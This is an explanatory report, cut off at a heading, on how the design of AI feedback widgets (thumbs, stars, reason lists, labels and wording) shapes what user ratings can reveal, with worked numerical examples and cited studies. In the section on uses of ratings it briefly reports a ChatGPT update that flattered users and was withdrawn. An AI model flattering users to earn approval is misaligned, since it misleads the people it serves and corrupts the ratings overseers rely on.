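# User ratings of AI answers: how the design of feedback widgets affects what the data can show

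## What does a feedback widget measure, and when is a rating too ambiguous to use?

A feedback widget is the set of buttons, labels, lists and text boxes a company uses to ask users to judge an AI system's answer. The most familiar example is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. Search engines, online shops and programming tools have similar controls beside their AI-generated text. The companies treat the clicks as a measure of quality, and some also use them to train models.

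Researchers call a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as pressing a button marked "good" or "bad", explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is what an analyst infers from the user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a question. Even explicit feedback can be hard to interpret, because people press the same button for very different reasons and most never press one. What a company can learn from it depends on which buttons it offered, what those buttons referred to and what its software stored with each click.

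### The parts of a widget

A user starts at the entry point, which is an icon, a link or a menu item, and then chooses from rating options such as thumbs-down, four stars or "partly". Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They describe the usual pattern as a two-way vote, most often thumbs, followed in many cases by a list of preset reasons, such as "inaccurate", and a comment box.

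According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, users click "Good response" or "Bad response" below a reply and can then select a reason, write a comment or attach the files from the conversation. These steps are optional, but Google advises users to pick a reason because it helps the company understand the rating. In ChatGPT, thumbs-down is both a rating and a way to report dangerous or unlawful content. OpenAI tells users making such a report to tap thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". A count of ChatGPT thumbs-downs alone therefore mixes complaints about dull or mistaken answers with reports of possible harm.

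Small differences in a widget's layout affect what its data can show. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline in Amazon's library of interface patterns, describes a widget in which a thumbs-down opens a box with reasons and a text field, while a thumbs-up only fills in the icon. A team that builds its widget this way collects explanations of what people disliked but not of what they liked. In the Playground, a page where developers try out models, OpenAI provides a thumbs-down button to organisations that turn on feedback, but thumbs-downs alone cannot show what share of users were satisfied.

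### What the user is rating

The unit of a rating is what the user judges, which can be one message, a whole conversation, or an agent session, where an AI assistant reads files, runs commands and edits code. The button's position does not always show which of these the user is rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which the AI model Claude might weaken a user's own judgement, used Claude's thumbs data and lists among its limitations that this feedback applies to entire conversations. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a conversation with twelve replies, the analyst has to guess which reply caused it.

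The unit also changes the response rate, the share of answers shown that receive a rating. Cider Chat, Google's assistant for programmers, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every reply. In the data behind *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users rated about 200 turns (0.6% of all turns) in about 120 conversations (2% of all conversations). The response rate is therefore more than three times as high when counted by conversation instead of by turn.

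Coding agents often have a survey for the session as a whole. Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?". OpenAI's Codex has a `/feedback` command, which sends logs to the maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. Users type that command when they have something to report, but Claude Code's question appears whether or not they do, so the two methods will collect different kinds of session.

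### What the software stores with a click

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send a company far more data than the user sees. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on the entire conversation behind a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that, for its commercial plans, the company stores the whole conversation and the model settings for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's identity before using the data. Google's *Feedback*, the policy for its developer site AI Studio, gives the most detailed list: prompts, responses, uploaded files, the rating, any reasons and comments, and the model and its parameters. When users choose between two answers side by side, Google also keeps the options they saw.

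Other makers store very little. According to Kilo's *Message Feedback*, the coding assistant sends the thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the names of the provider and model. For traffic through Kilo's own gateway, it also sends a request number that lets the company match the rating to a session. Users can withdraw or reverse a rating by clicking again. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the Claude Code survey records the rating but nothing from the session. Anthropic then asks separately for permission to upload the transcript, and says it does not train on the response to either question.

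A reviewer can see what a user was reacting to only if the company keeps the conversation as well as the score. It also helps to record the times when nobody clicked. The logs that organisations can collect from Anthropic's Claude Code include one event when the survey appears and another when the user responds, linked by a shared identifier. An organisation can therefore count the surveys that people ignored, which it couldn't do from a log of clicks alone.

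### Four uses of the same click

Companies put ratings to at least four uses, and a rating that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

Finding bad answers requires less from ratings than other uses do. Ten thumbs-downs on answers about refunds are enough to justify checking the refund page, even if those ten customers are not typical and hundreds of others gave no rating. The company needs to see the conversations, and a fair proportion of the flagged answers must be worth reading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that they will be, since it says that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". It describes a ChatGPT update that flattered users and that OpenAI withdrew within days.

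A biased measure can still track quality over time, but only if the widget, the users and the kinds of question stay roughly the same. Suppose a company moves its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons out of a menu and places them directly below the answer. Mildly satisfied users who would never have opened the menu now click, and the share of positive ratings rises even though the answers have not changed.

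To compare two versions of a model, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they assign users to the versions at random so that changes in the season or the user base affect both groups. But when feedback is rare, the test needs a lot of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, which about 0.1% of messages receive. They gave each version in their test at least a million prompts. At that rate, a million messages yield about 1,000 hearts, and an improvement of 9.7%, the smaller of the two gains they measured, would add about 97. If the hearts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(1,000 + 1,097) ≈ 46, so even with a million messages per version, a gain of nearly a tenth is only about two standard errors above zero.

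A rating has to meet the highest standard when it is used for training, because the company adjusts the model to earn more of whatever the rating rewards. Han and colleagues look for a signal that is common enough, correlates with long-term satisfaction, and is plainly positive or negative. They chose the heart on those grounds. Their training set had a million examples, 10% of them positive. If those 100,000 hearts were all different, collecting them would take about 100 million messages. The negative examples are less clearly judgements, because every message without a heart counted as negative, whether people disliked the answer or liked it but didn't react.

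### Four terms for judging a rating

The target quality is the property of the answer that the evaluator wants to measure. For an assistant on a software company's help site, it might be correctness (whether the steps in the answer work), tone, or whether the customer still had to phone. "Quality" alone is too vague, since an answer can be correct but also curt and useless to the person who asked.

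Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Han and colleagues noticed that their model of heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. The heart is therefore not a valid measure of whether the chatbot did the right thing when it refuses a request.

Reliability is the degree to which ratings of the same answer agree across people or occasions. If ten customers rate the same instructions for resetting a password, reliability is high when nine approve and low when they split five and five. Agreement doesn't guarantee validity, because all ten might approve of clear, courteous instructions that include a step that no longer works.

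Selection bias arises when the rated answers, or the people who rate, differ from the rest. If a company's AI gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, and customers rate 1% of the good and 10% of the bad, the company receives 8 ratings of good answers and 20 of bad ones. Only 29% of the rated answers are good, compared with 80% of all answers.

### An invented example

The following widget is invented. A software company has an AI assistant on its help site, and below each answer it prints the question "How was this answer?" with three buttons: "Great", "OK" and "Not what I expected". The company wants to know how often the assistant is correct. Here are some of the judgements that a customer could be recording with each button:

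- **"Great"**: the steps worked; the answer sounds convincing, but the customer has not tried it yet; the customer is saying thank you.
- **"OK"**: the answer is right but long-winded; half of it is right; the customer has read it and takes "OK" for the button that closes the box.
- **"Not what I expected"**: the answer is wrong; it is about a different product; it is correct but unwelcome, for instance that the deadline for a refund has passed; it is better than the customer had hoped.

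One problem is that the buttons do not form a single scale. "Great" and "OK" describe how good the answer was, while "Not what I expected" compares it with what the customer expected. A customer who receives a surprisingly good answer could honestly press either "Great" or "Not what I expected".

Suppose that 500 customers rate an answer in March and another 500 in April, and the company's dashboard shows the same counts in both months. In March the assistant is working well, and most people who press "Not what I expected" have just learned that they will not get a refund. Before April the company rearranges its billing pages, but the assistant keeps describing the old ones. In April fewer people ask about refunds, many more receive useless directions, and some press "Great" before trying them.

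| Button | Clicks in each month | Correct answers, March | Correct answers, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 200 | 190 | 120 |
| "OK" | 150 | 130 | 40 |
| "Not what I expected" | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 450 (90%) | 180 (36%) |

The company sees only the second column. Correctness has fallen from 90% to 36%, but the dashboard shows no change. The numbers are extreme for clarity, but the recorded counts are consistent with them.

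The option "Not what I expected" is ambiguous because users choose it for different reasons, and the recorded data don't show which. A prototype that Frik and colleagues tested with eBay users included a similar preset reason, "Not what I was looking for". Several participants found it vague and thought a thumbs-down already conveyed the same thing.

Whether a rating option is too ambiguous depends on the target quality. In *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, HighLevel, which sells marketing software, gives examples of useful comments to add to a rating. One is that the answer ignored a 100-word limit, another is that it used the wrong contact name, and a third is that its tone was too casual for a legal client. If the company wants to find answers that need attention, a plain thumbs-down is enough, because all three complaints identify such answers. If it wants a factual error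 rate, only the wrong name counts, and a thumbs-down alone doesn't distinguish that complaint from the other two. An option is unusable for a given purpose when people choose it for reasons that imply different things about the target quality and nothing else in the record shows which reason applied.

### Why more clicks do not help

Ambiguity is different from random noise, though both make individual ratings hard to trust. A customer in a bad mood gives a lower rating than usual, and another taps the wrong button on a phone. If such accidents are independent, their effect on the average shrinks as ratings accumulate. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* independent ratings is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). "Not what I expected" received 30% of the clicks, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 ratings and about 0.2 with 50,000. Even customers who press buttons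 at random do limited damage to a comparison. If they make up a tenth of the raters for each of two versions of the assistant, they pull both sets of results towards an equal split among the three buttons. The version that the other customers rate "Great" more often still gets the larger share of "Great" ratings, and enough data will show the difference.

For the ambiguous option, the quantity that the company wants is a different one:

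P(correct | option) = Σ P(reason | option) × P(correct | reason)

When a customer presses this button, the chance that the answer is correct is an average of the chances for each possible reason for pressing it, weighted by how common each reason is. Counting more clicks improves the estimate of how often people press the button, but it doesn't show how common each reason is. With 50,000 ratings, the company would know the share of "Not what I expected" to within a fraction of a percentage point, but 87% of the answers rated that way could be correct, as in March, or 13%, as in April.

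To tell which of those two possibilities is right, the company needs to ask customers their reason when they click or review the conversations. If it kept the conversations, reviewers could read a random 50 of the 150 answers for which customers clicked the button. They would find about 43 correct answers in March and about 7 in April.

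## How do people read the buttons, labels and reason lists?

Asking customers why they clicked helps only if they read the buttons and reasons the way the company's analysts do. Frik and colleagues, who provide the most detailed evidence on this, found that people misread feedback widgets in several ways, many of which bias the counts in a predictable direction. Some of the misreadings come from wording faults that survey researchers have known about for decades.

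### How the eBay study worked

Frik and colleagues began with 40 popular products that had generative AI features. Eight gave users no way to comment on the AI's output. The other 32 were 10 dedicated AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, 5 features on shopping sites, 11 in other websites and apps, and 6 from eBay. They recorded each feedback widget's wording, icons and sequence of screens.

They then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, product managers, engineers and legal staff, to evaluate 12 of these products. Each evaluator received three at random, scored them on 11 criteria such as clarity of wording, and wrote down any problems.

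Finally, the researchers interviewed 13 American eBay users for an hour each over video. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and imagined that something had gone wrong, such as an inaccurate or offensive response. They then used a clickable prototype to try to report the problem while thinking aloud. Afterwards the interviewers went through the screens one by one and asked what the participant had understood.

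Interviews like these are good at uncovering misreadings but poor at showing how common they are. If one user in ten misreads a label, a sample of 13 has a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of including nobody who does. All the participants used eBay, they were aged 36 to 70, and five used its AI features less than once a year. They were reacting to imagined problems, and the researchers changed some of the wording between sessions. The study mostly reports results as "some" or "most participants". Nobody tried the prototype in a live product, so the study can't show whether clearer labels lead to more accurate data.

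Two of the four authors are eBay employees. An eBay grant paid for the work of the other two, who ran and analysed the interviews.

### One answer or the whole feature?

Participants disagreed about what the thumbs rated, even when the feature had produced only one visible item. Some thought they rated that item, and others thought they rated the whole feature. When the thumbs lay on top of a generated image, people were more likely to think they rated the image, but not everyone did. Replies that combined text with recommended listings caused more confusion. Some participants and evaluators thought the thumbs rated only the listings, some thought they rated the listings and the text, and others thought they rated the whole feature.

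Some users rate the feature in general instead of the answer, so an answer's score partly reflects opinions about the feature. Suppose that 90% of users would approve of answer A and 50% of answer B, while 70% like the feature. If 40% of raters judge the feature, A's approval is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, and B's is 58%. The real gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 24. Reviewers will also open some thumbs-downs and find nothing wrong with the answer, because the user was complaining about the feature.

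Participants were also unsure what they were supposed to rate on a five-star scale, and one said it had "too many shades of gray". Three stars could mean that the answer was mediocre, or that the answer was excellent but the user finds the feature mediocre, and adding points to the scale does not remove this ambiguity.

### Complaints that go elsewhere

Participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant response had no trouble choosing the thumb buttons. Those who imagined something potentially harmful, or a technical fault, sometimes skipped the thumbs and instead searched the menus for a way to report the problem, looked for customer support, or expected to tell the chatbot directly. Some had assumed that the thumbs only recorded a vote and did not lead to a form.

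Thumbs-downs will therefore undercount serious problems relative to minor ones. Suppose 1,000 people receive a dull answer and 100 receive a harmful one. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second press thumbs-down, the company records 50 complaints about dullness and one about harm. Dull answers then look 50 times as common as harmful ones in the data, though they were only 10 times as common. In ChatGPT, thumbs-down is also the first step in reporting dangerous content, so some users with a serious complaint may never find the reporting form.

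A separate button for serious problems can split complaints of the same kind between two totals. When Frik and colleagues put a flag beside the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, some participants could not tell how it differed from thumbs-down. If users choose between the flag and thumbs-down more or less arbitrarily, each total is too low.

Some products let people leave positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on a phone. If more of their users switch to phones, the share of positive ratings falls even though the answers are no worse.

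Users can also be wrong about whether they have left a rating. In some products, clicking a filled-in thumb empties it. Participants were unsure what this meant, and some said they would think it was a glitch or worry that their feedback had been lost. A company that treats the second click as a withdrawal may therefore delete ratings that users meant to keep.

### What people make of the reasons

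Preset reasons can be ambiguous too, even though they should make a thumbs-down clearer. The eBay evaluators, who work on AI features or advise on them, found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". For example, if a customer asks how to cancel an annual plan and the assistant correctly explains how to cancel a monthly one, the answer is irrelevant to the question but also wrong for that customer.

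When users confuse two reasons, the totals for those reasons become more alike. Suppose that 100 users are really complaining about irrelevance and 50 about inaccuracy, and that 30% of each group choose the other label. The company counts 70 + 15 = 85 complaints of irrelevance and 35 + 30 = 65 of inaccuracy, a ratio of about 1.3 to one instead of two to one. A team deciding whether to improve its search system or its fact-checking would greatly underestimate the difference between the two problems.

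With other labels, some complaints go unrecorded. Participants did not understand "unsafe" well and seemed to think mainly of physical danger, not of harassment or bullying. A low count for "unsafe" would therefore be weak evidence of how common abusive language is. Participants also doubted that they could recognise a breach of copyright or privacy law, so the number of people who choose those reasons depends partly on how confident they are about the law.

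Participants chose some reasons together. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", which also appeared with "Harmful or unsafe". Adding up the totals for these reasons would count a single complaint two or three times. The evaluators and researchers also found that products on the market listed reasons few customers would understand, such as "being lazy" and "overactive refusal".

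The prototype showed the reasons as rounded buttons and let people choose several, but most participants were unsure about this or assumed they could choose only one. Checkboxes made it clearer, though several people still weren't sure. Because of this confusion, the company would be collecting, in the same column, every reason from users who knew they could choose several but only the main reason from users who didn't.

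A list that lets people choose only one reason can produce false trends. Suppose 100 people complain each month. In March, 60 choose tone and 40 choose inaccuracy. In April the assistant makes more factual mistakes, and 30 people who would have chosen tone choose inaccuracy instead. The count for tone falls from 60 to 30, although the assistant is just as rude as before.

The label on the comment box, "Do you have any other feedback? (Optional)", also misled some participants, who thought the box was only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had already chosen "Inaccurate" might then leave the box empty instead of explaining which fact was wrong. Comments would over-represent unusual problems, and the company would have the fewest explanations for the most common ones.

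Comments are also hard to interpret when a form asks several questions at once. A post on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers discuss bugs and plans, criticises a feedback form for this. Readers who had found what they wanted saw the headline "Would you like to add a comment?", while grey text inside the box asked how the article could be improved. Readers who had not found it were asked both for suggestions and what they had been looking for. Someone reviewing a comment such as "the date of the treaty" could not tell whether the reader wanted to know the date or thought it was wrong.

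### Faults known from survey research

A double-barrelled question, such as "Was this answer accurate and easy to follow?", asks about two things but allows only one reply. Suppose that 90% of answers are accurate and 80% are easy to follow, that the two qualities are independent, and that customers say yes only when an answer has both. The share of yeses is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If accuracy drops to 80% while clarity rises to 90%, the share is still 72%, so the company doesn't notice that its assistant makes twice as many mistakes.

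A preset reason can also cover two different problems. "Inaccurate or unrealistic", one of the options in the eBay prototype, applies to both a wrong price in a text and an implausible picture. Combining reasons loses little information, however, when users cannot tell them apart, which is why Frik and colleagues suggest a single option for possible legal, copyright and privacy problems.

Agree/disagree questions are vulnerable to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People may agree out of politeness or because it takes less thought than working out their real opinion. Estimates of how many respondents do this range from 10% to 20%. The psychologist Douglas Jackson demonstrated the effect by giving the same people a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes and a version with every statement reversed. People who agreed with one version should have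 disagreed with the other, but those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other too.

Suppose that a fraction *a* of customers agree with any statement, and that a fraction *p* of the rest think the answer is accurate. The share who agree with each of two opposite statements is then:

"This answer was accurate": *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

"This answer contained errors": *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

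If *a* is 15% and *p* is 60%, 66% of users agree with the first statement and 49% with the second. A company that used only the first statement would report that 66% of users found the answer accurate. If it used only the second, it would report 51%. The two shares of agreement add up to 100% plus *a*, so a company can estimate *a* by showing each statement to a random half of its users, adding the two shares and subtracting 100%, which gives 15% here. This assumes that the two statements differ in no other way.

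"Was this helpful?" with "Yes" and "No" buttons invites people to agree. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with no accompanying text probably do this less, and people with no opinion can ignore them. A widget could instead ask a direct question, such as "How accurate was this answer?", with options from "not at all" to "completely".

Reversing a question can change the results for other reasons too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a study of how people label hate speech, cites survey research in which people responded differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Similarly, the share of customers who say an AI answer is complete and the share who say it leaves something out may not add up to 100%.

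Vague terms are especially common in feedback widgets, and "helpful" is probably the most common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the word in relation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. It points out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. For a user who says they have lost their job, a list of benefits offices might be informative but not emotionally supportive.

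Asking the same people again would not reveal the problem because, as Ghafouri and colleagues explain, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent ratings. If people disagree because they want different things from the assistant, the company might offer them different answers, but if they understand the question differently, it should rewrite the question.

The British Department for Education's *Removing the yes and no options from the feedback bar* describes a website without any AI, where each page asked "Is this page helpful?" When someone clicked "No" on the page about bursaries and scholarships, the team couldn't tell whether information was missing or the person was unhappy that there was no funding for their subject. The department decided the clicks were not useful and removed the question.

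Frik and colleagues also worry that labeling the thumbs "Helpful" and "Not helpful" could lead users to focus on usefulness and overlook problems such as bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

The options in a list can also overlap or leave gaps. Suppose 60 people complain that an answer left something out, and the list offers "Incomplete", "Too short" and "Missing information". If they divide evenly, each option gets 20 clicks. "Wrong tone", with 30 clicks, then ranks first, although only half as many people complained about it.

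When a list lacks the reason people want to give, they either pick the nearest option or give up. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected required people to choose a reason even if none fitted. Every list covered the quality of the output, but only some mentioned harm, bias or offensive content. A company whose list has no option for bias will receive no complaints under that heading, even if its users have seen biased answers. An "Other" option helps, although the evaluators thought that without a text box it would suggest that the company only wanted predictable responses.

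### Experiments that change the wording

A company could measure the effect of wording directly by asking a random half of its users "Was this answer helpful?" and the other half "Was this answer correct?" No published experiment appears to have done this with AI answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest experiments used older chatbots, news posts or simple games.

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tested 13 questions for comparing chatbots. Crowdworkers saw two conversations side by side, one with a human speaker and one with a weak chatbot, and had to choose between the speakers. Each question received about 20 responses. These are the results for the four questions about which speaker was more interesting:

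| Question | Share choosing the more popular speaker |
|---|---|
| One speaker is interesting and one boring; which is more interesting? (paraphrased) | 86.7% |
| "Which speaker is more interesting to talk to?" | 81.5% |
| "Who would you rather talk to for fun?" | 70.8% |
| "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" | 69.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that wording matters, but they have too little data to show it for these questions. The gap between the best and worst questions is 17 percentage points. With 20 responses to each, the standard error of that gap is about 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. All the responses to these four questions also concerned a single pair of conversations. The experiment measured reliability rather than validity, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree with one another without having understood the question as the researchers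 intended.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on social media. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, showed 106 people 100 news posts, half of them true and half false. Each post had four buttons, labelled "like", "dislike", "trust" and "distrust", and participants could press as many as they wanted or none. For each button, the researchers calculated how much more often people used it correctly than incorrectly. For "trust", this was the share of true posts they trusted minus the share of false posts they trusted.

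The average difference was 12.7 percentage points for "trust" and "distrust" and 4.7 points for "like" and "dislike". This was a large effect, with the type of button accounting for about half of the variation in these scores that other factors did not explain (partial η² = 0.48). The contrast is clearest for the negative buttons. Globig and colleagues' averages imply that people pressed "distrust" on about 42% of false posts and 26% of true ones, but "dislike" on about 25% and 22%. A "dislike" was therefore a very weak sign that a post was false. A second group of participants produced the same pattern.

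This suggests that a company interested in correctness should ask whether an answer is correct, not whether people like it. The effect might be smaller in a feedback widget, though. Participants saw all four buttons together, which probably encouraged them to use "trust" for truth and "like" for taste. With only "like" and "dislike" available, some might have used "dislike" for posts they thought were false. Even "distrust" appeared on about a quarter of the true posts. Answers to a question about correctness still depend on what the user knows, and people often ask an AI system about things they don't know.

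Changing the wording can also have effects that the designer did not intend. In the experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared two routes for a delivery vehicle in a simple grid game. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. Both alternative questions moved choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small, and only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was statistically significant. In a second version of the game, which included random events, neither of two alternative questions had a significant effect of the kind intended, and one significantly shifted choices towards a criterion that a different question was meant to encourage.

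Ratings may depend on what people have to do before they rate, as well as on the widget's wording. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), participants chose between two versions of an AI answer, one of which marked the false statements. In one experiment, they significantly preferred the unmarked version. In another, 75 people had to check specific sentences from the version they preferred, and 51% of choices were for the unmarked version and 49% for the marked one. These results don't establish that checking made people care more about accuracy, because a significant preference in one experiment and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two differ.

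Many older studies that asked people to rate AI-generated text are of limited use as evidence here because they did not publish their questions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites two surveys of the field, which found that only 35% and 16% of papers shared the questions they asked raters. For the rest, readers can't check whether the wording was vague or leading, or whether two studies that report different scores for "quality" asked people the same thing.

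## Do thumbs, stars, sliders or side-by-side choices tell you more?

After choosing a clear question, a company has to decide how users will reply. Thumbs offer two options, stars usually five and a slider about a hundred. In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two answers and picks the better one. Extra options let people express more, but they take longer to use, and people may not use them consistently.

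Most of the research on this trade-off is about recommender systems, the software that companies such as Netflix use to suggest films. Besides the number of options, formats differ in their visual metaphor, their numbering and whether they have a neutral position, according to *How scales influence user rating behavior in recommender systems* (Vernero, 2019). A company that replaces stars with thumbs therefore changes several things at once.

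### How many bits a rating carries

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, measure the information in a rating in bits. One bit is what you learn from the reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely. They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

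The sum covers every combination of values of X and Y. If X and Y are unrelated, P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

Kluver and colleagues estimate how much information a rating carries about a person's preference. Because nobody can observe a preference directly, they use data from people who rated the same film twice. If the preference is the only link between the two ratings, the first rating can't carry more information about the second than it carries about the preference. One rating therefore carries at least as much information about the preference as the two ratings share.

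If half of all ratings are thumbs-up and people who rate a film again choose the same thumb 86% of the time, their first and second ratings share 1 + 0.86 log₂ 0.86 + 0.14 log₂ 0.14 ≈ 0.42 bits of information. The amount would be 1 bit if everyone repeated their first rating and zero if everyone chose at random.

Kluver and colleagues applied the measure to film ratings from an earlier experiment. A two-point scale carried 0.423 bits, a six-point scale 0.825 bits and a ten-point scale (five stars in half-star steps) 0.813 bits. Six options therefore carried almost twice as much information as two, but ten carried no more than six. In their simulations, information also rose with the number of options and then levelled off, and it levelled off at a lower value when ratings were noisier.

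These estimates assume that the two ratings are separate judgements. They overstate the information ratings provide if people remember their first rating and repeat it, and understate it if people's tastes have changed in between. The bits measure information about what people prefer, not about whether an answer is correct.

Lopsided ratings also carry less information. If 90% of clicks are thumbs-up, a click carries at most 0.47 bits on average, however consistent people are, because the company could have guessed most clicks in advance.

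### What the extra options cost

Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, asked 348 people to use four formats to rate films and the helpfulness of product reviews. The shares in the table are out of all the items participants saw. The last column gives participants' average agreement, from 1 to 5, with a statement that they liked using the format.

| Format | Seconds per film | Seconds per product review | Share of items rated | Satisfaction |
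|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" button only | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

People rated the smallest share of items with the "like" button, partly because those who disliked an item had no button to press. With the other formats, people rated slightly fewer items as the number of options grew.

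Rating an AI answer is more like rating a product review than a film, because the user has to read the answer before judging it. For reviews, stars took less than a second longer than thumbs, and across both reviews and films the difference was not statistically significant. Sparling and Sen also tried to measure mental effort by timing how quickly people noticed a button turning red, and only the "like" button was clearly easier than the rest. Effort is therefore a weak argument for choosing thumbs over stars. However, these participants had agreed to take a survey and earned points for speed, and someone in the middle of a task might be put off by much less effort.

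Kluver and colleagues divided their own estimates of the information in each rating by Sparling and Sen's timings. Thumbs yield about 0.108 bits per second (0.423 bits / 3.91 seconds) and the ten-point scale about 0.188, so the ten-point scale collects more information in the same amount of a rater's time.

Most users never click a feedback widget, so companies usually run short of ratings rather than raters' time. It is therefore more useful to compare widgets by bits per answer shown, which is the bits per rating multiplied by the response rate. Kluver and colleagues estimate 0.423 bits per rating for thumbs and 0.813 for a ten-point scale, so thumbs collect more information if they attract more than about 1.9 times as many ratings.

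### Why YouTube and Netflix gave up stars

In *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* (2009), YouTube published a graph in which the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars, and asked whether thumbs would work better. According to Sparling and Sen, two, three and four stars together made up only 5% of ratings. Viewers were already using the stars like thumbs, so YouTube lost very little information when it removed the middle options, a change eWeek reported.

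Netflix replaced its stars with thumbs in 2017. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that the company had tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of users the year before, and the number of ratings tripled. If thumbs carry 0.423 bits per rating and stars carry 0.813, three thumbs ratings would yield about 1.27 bits, over 50% more than one star rating.

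Thumbs under an AI answer won't necessarily bring the same increase in ratings. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members had misunderstood the stars. On shopping and review sites, a star rating contributes to a public average, but at Netflix it adjusted the member's own suggestions. Members understood that thumbs did this, so some of the increase probably came from the clearer purpose rather than from having fewer options. Rating also benefited members directly, because a thumbs-down removed the title from their homepage. Netflix published the number of ratings but did not report whether they predicted people's tastes any better.

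*The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender*, a 2022 study, offers some independent support for Netflix's choice. It found that, in most cases, even a small drop in the number of ratings affected a recommender system more than a coarser scale did. But Netflix found two thumbs too few, and in *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* it announced a third button, "Double Thumbs Up", because people's feelings could go beyond a simple like or dislike.

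### Labels on the points

When nearly everyone gives five stars, a company can also keep the scale and change what the points mean. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed an experiment on a large website where clients hire freelancers. The site added a question to its feedback form and randomly varied the wording of the answer options. Some clients saw numbers, while others saw mostly positive phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired" or adjectives such as "Fantastic!"

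With stars, 80.6% of freelancers received the top rating, compared with fewer than 35.8% with the verbal scales. Garg and Johari suggest that clients don't feel dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, because five stars has come to mean "acceptable", but find it harder to call someone the best freelancer they have ever hired when it isn't true.

The labels also predicted clients' later behavior better than the stars did. Clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top verbal rating than after giving the top star rating. Some of this difference arises because the top label was rarer, and any stricter standard would pick out a better group. But four-fifths of freelancers had five stars, so the star scale could barely distinguish that group.

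Ratings of AI answers may be less inflated than ratings of freelancers to begin with, because a client may hesitate to damage a freelancer's income and chatbot users have no such concern. Labels like these also add detail only at the top of the scale. They would help a company tell excellent answers from adequate ones, but a company looking for errors needs more detail at the bottom, such as separate labels for "one detail was wrong" and "I couldn't use any of it".

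### What three stars can mean

A rating in the middle of a scale is also ambiguous. One user may give three stars because the whole answer was average, another because the first half was excellent and the second half wrong, and a third because they asked about tax law and can't judge the reply. A company would respond differently to each of these users, but it can't tell them apart by their ratings.

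Raters who can't judge an answer can distort a comparison. Suppose two versions of an assistant are equally good, and everyone able to judge them gives 4.5 stars on average. Version A mostly gets simple questions, and 10% of its raters can't judge the answer. Version B gets technical questions, and 40% can't. If everyone who can't judge chooses three stars, A scores 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.35 and B scores 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.9. If they used a "can't tell" button instead, both versions would score 4.5, and the company would also learn that many users can't check B's answers.

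Removing the midpoint doesn't solve this. One of the scales in Kluver and colleagues' data ran from −3 to +3 without a zero, so people with mixed feelings or no opinion had to lean one way. Survey researchers have long debated whether to also offer "don't know", because people who do have an opinion can choose it to avoid working out what they think. This matters less in a feedback widget, since users who want to avoid the effort can ignore the widget.

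Some evidence suggests that people don't choose middle ratings just to save effort. In Sparling and Sen's study, people spent about 2.5 seconds longer on product reviews they gave three stars than on those they gave one. They may have been weighing good points against bad, or struggling to form any opinion.

### A slider with 100 positions

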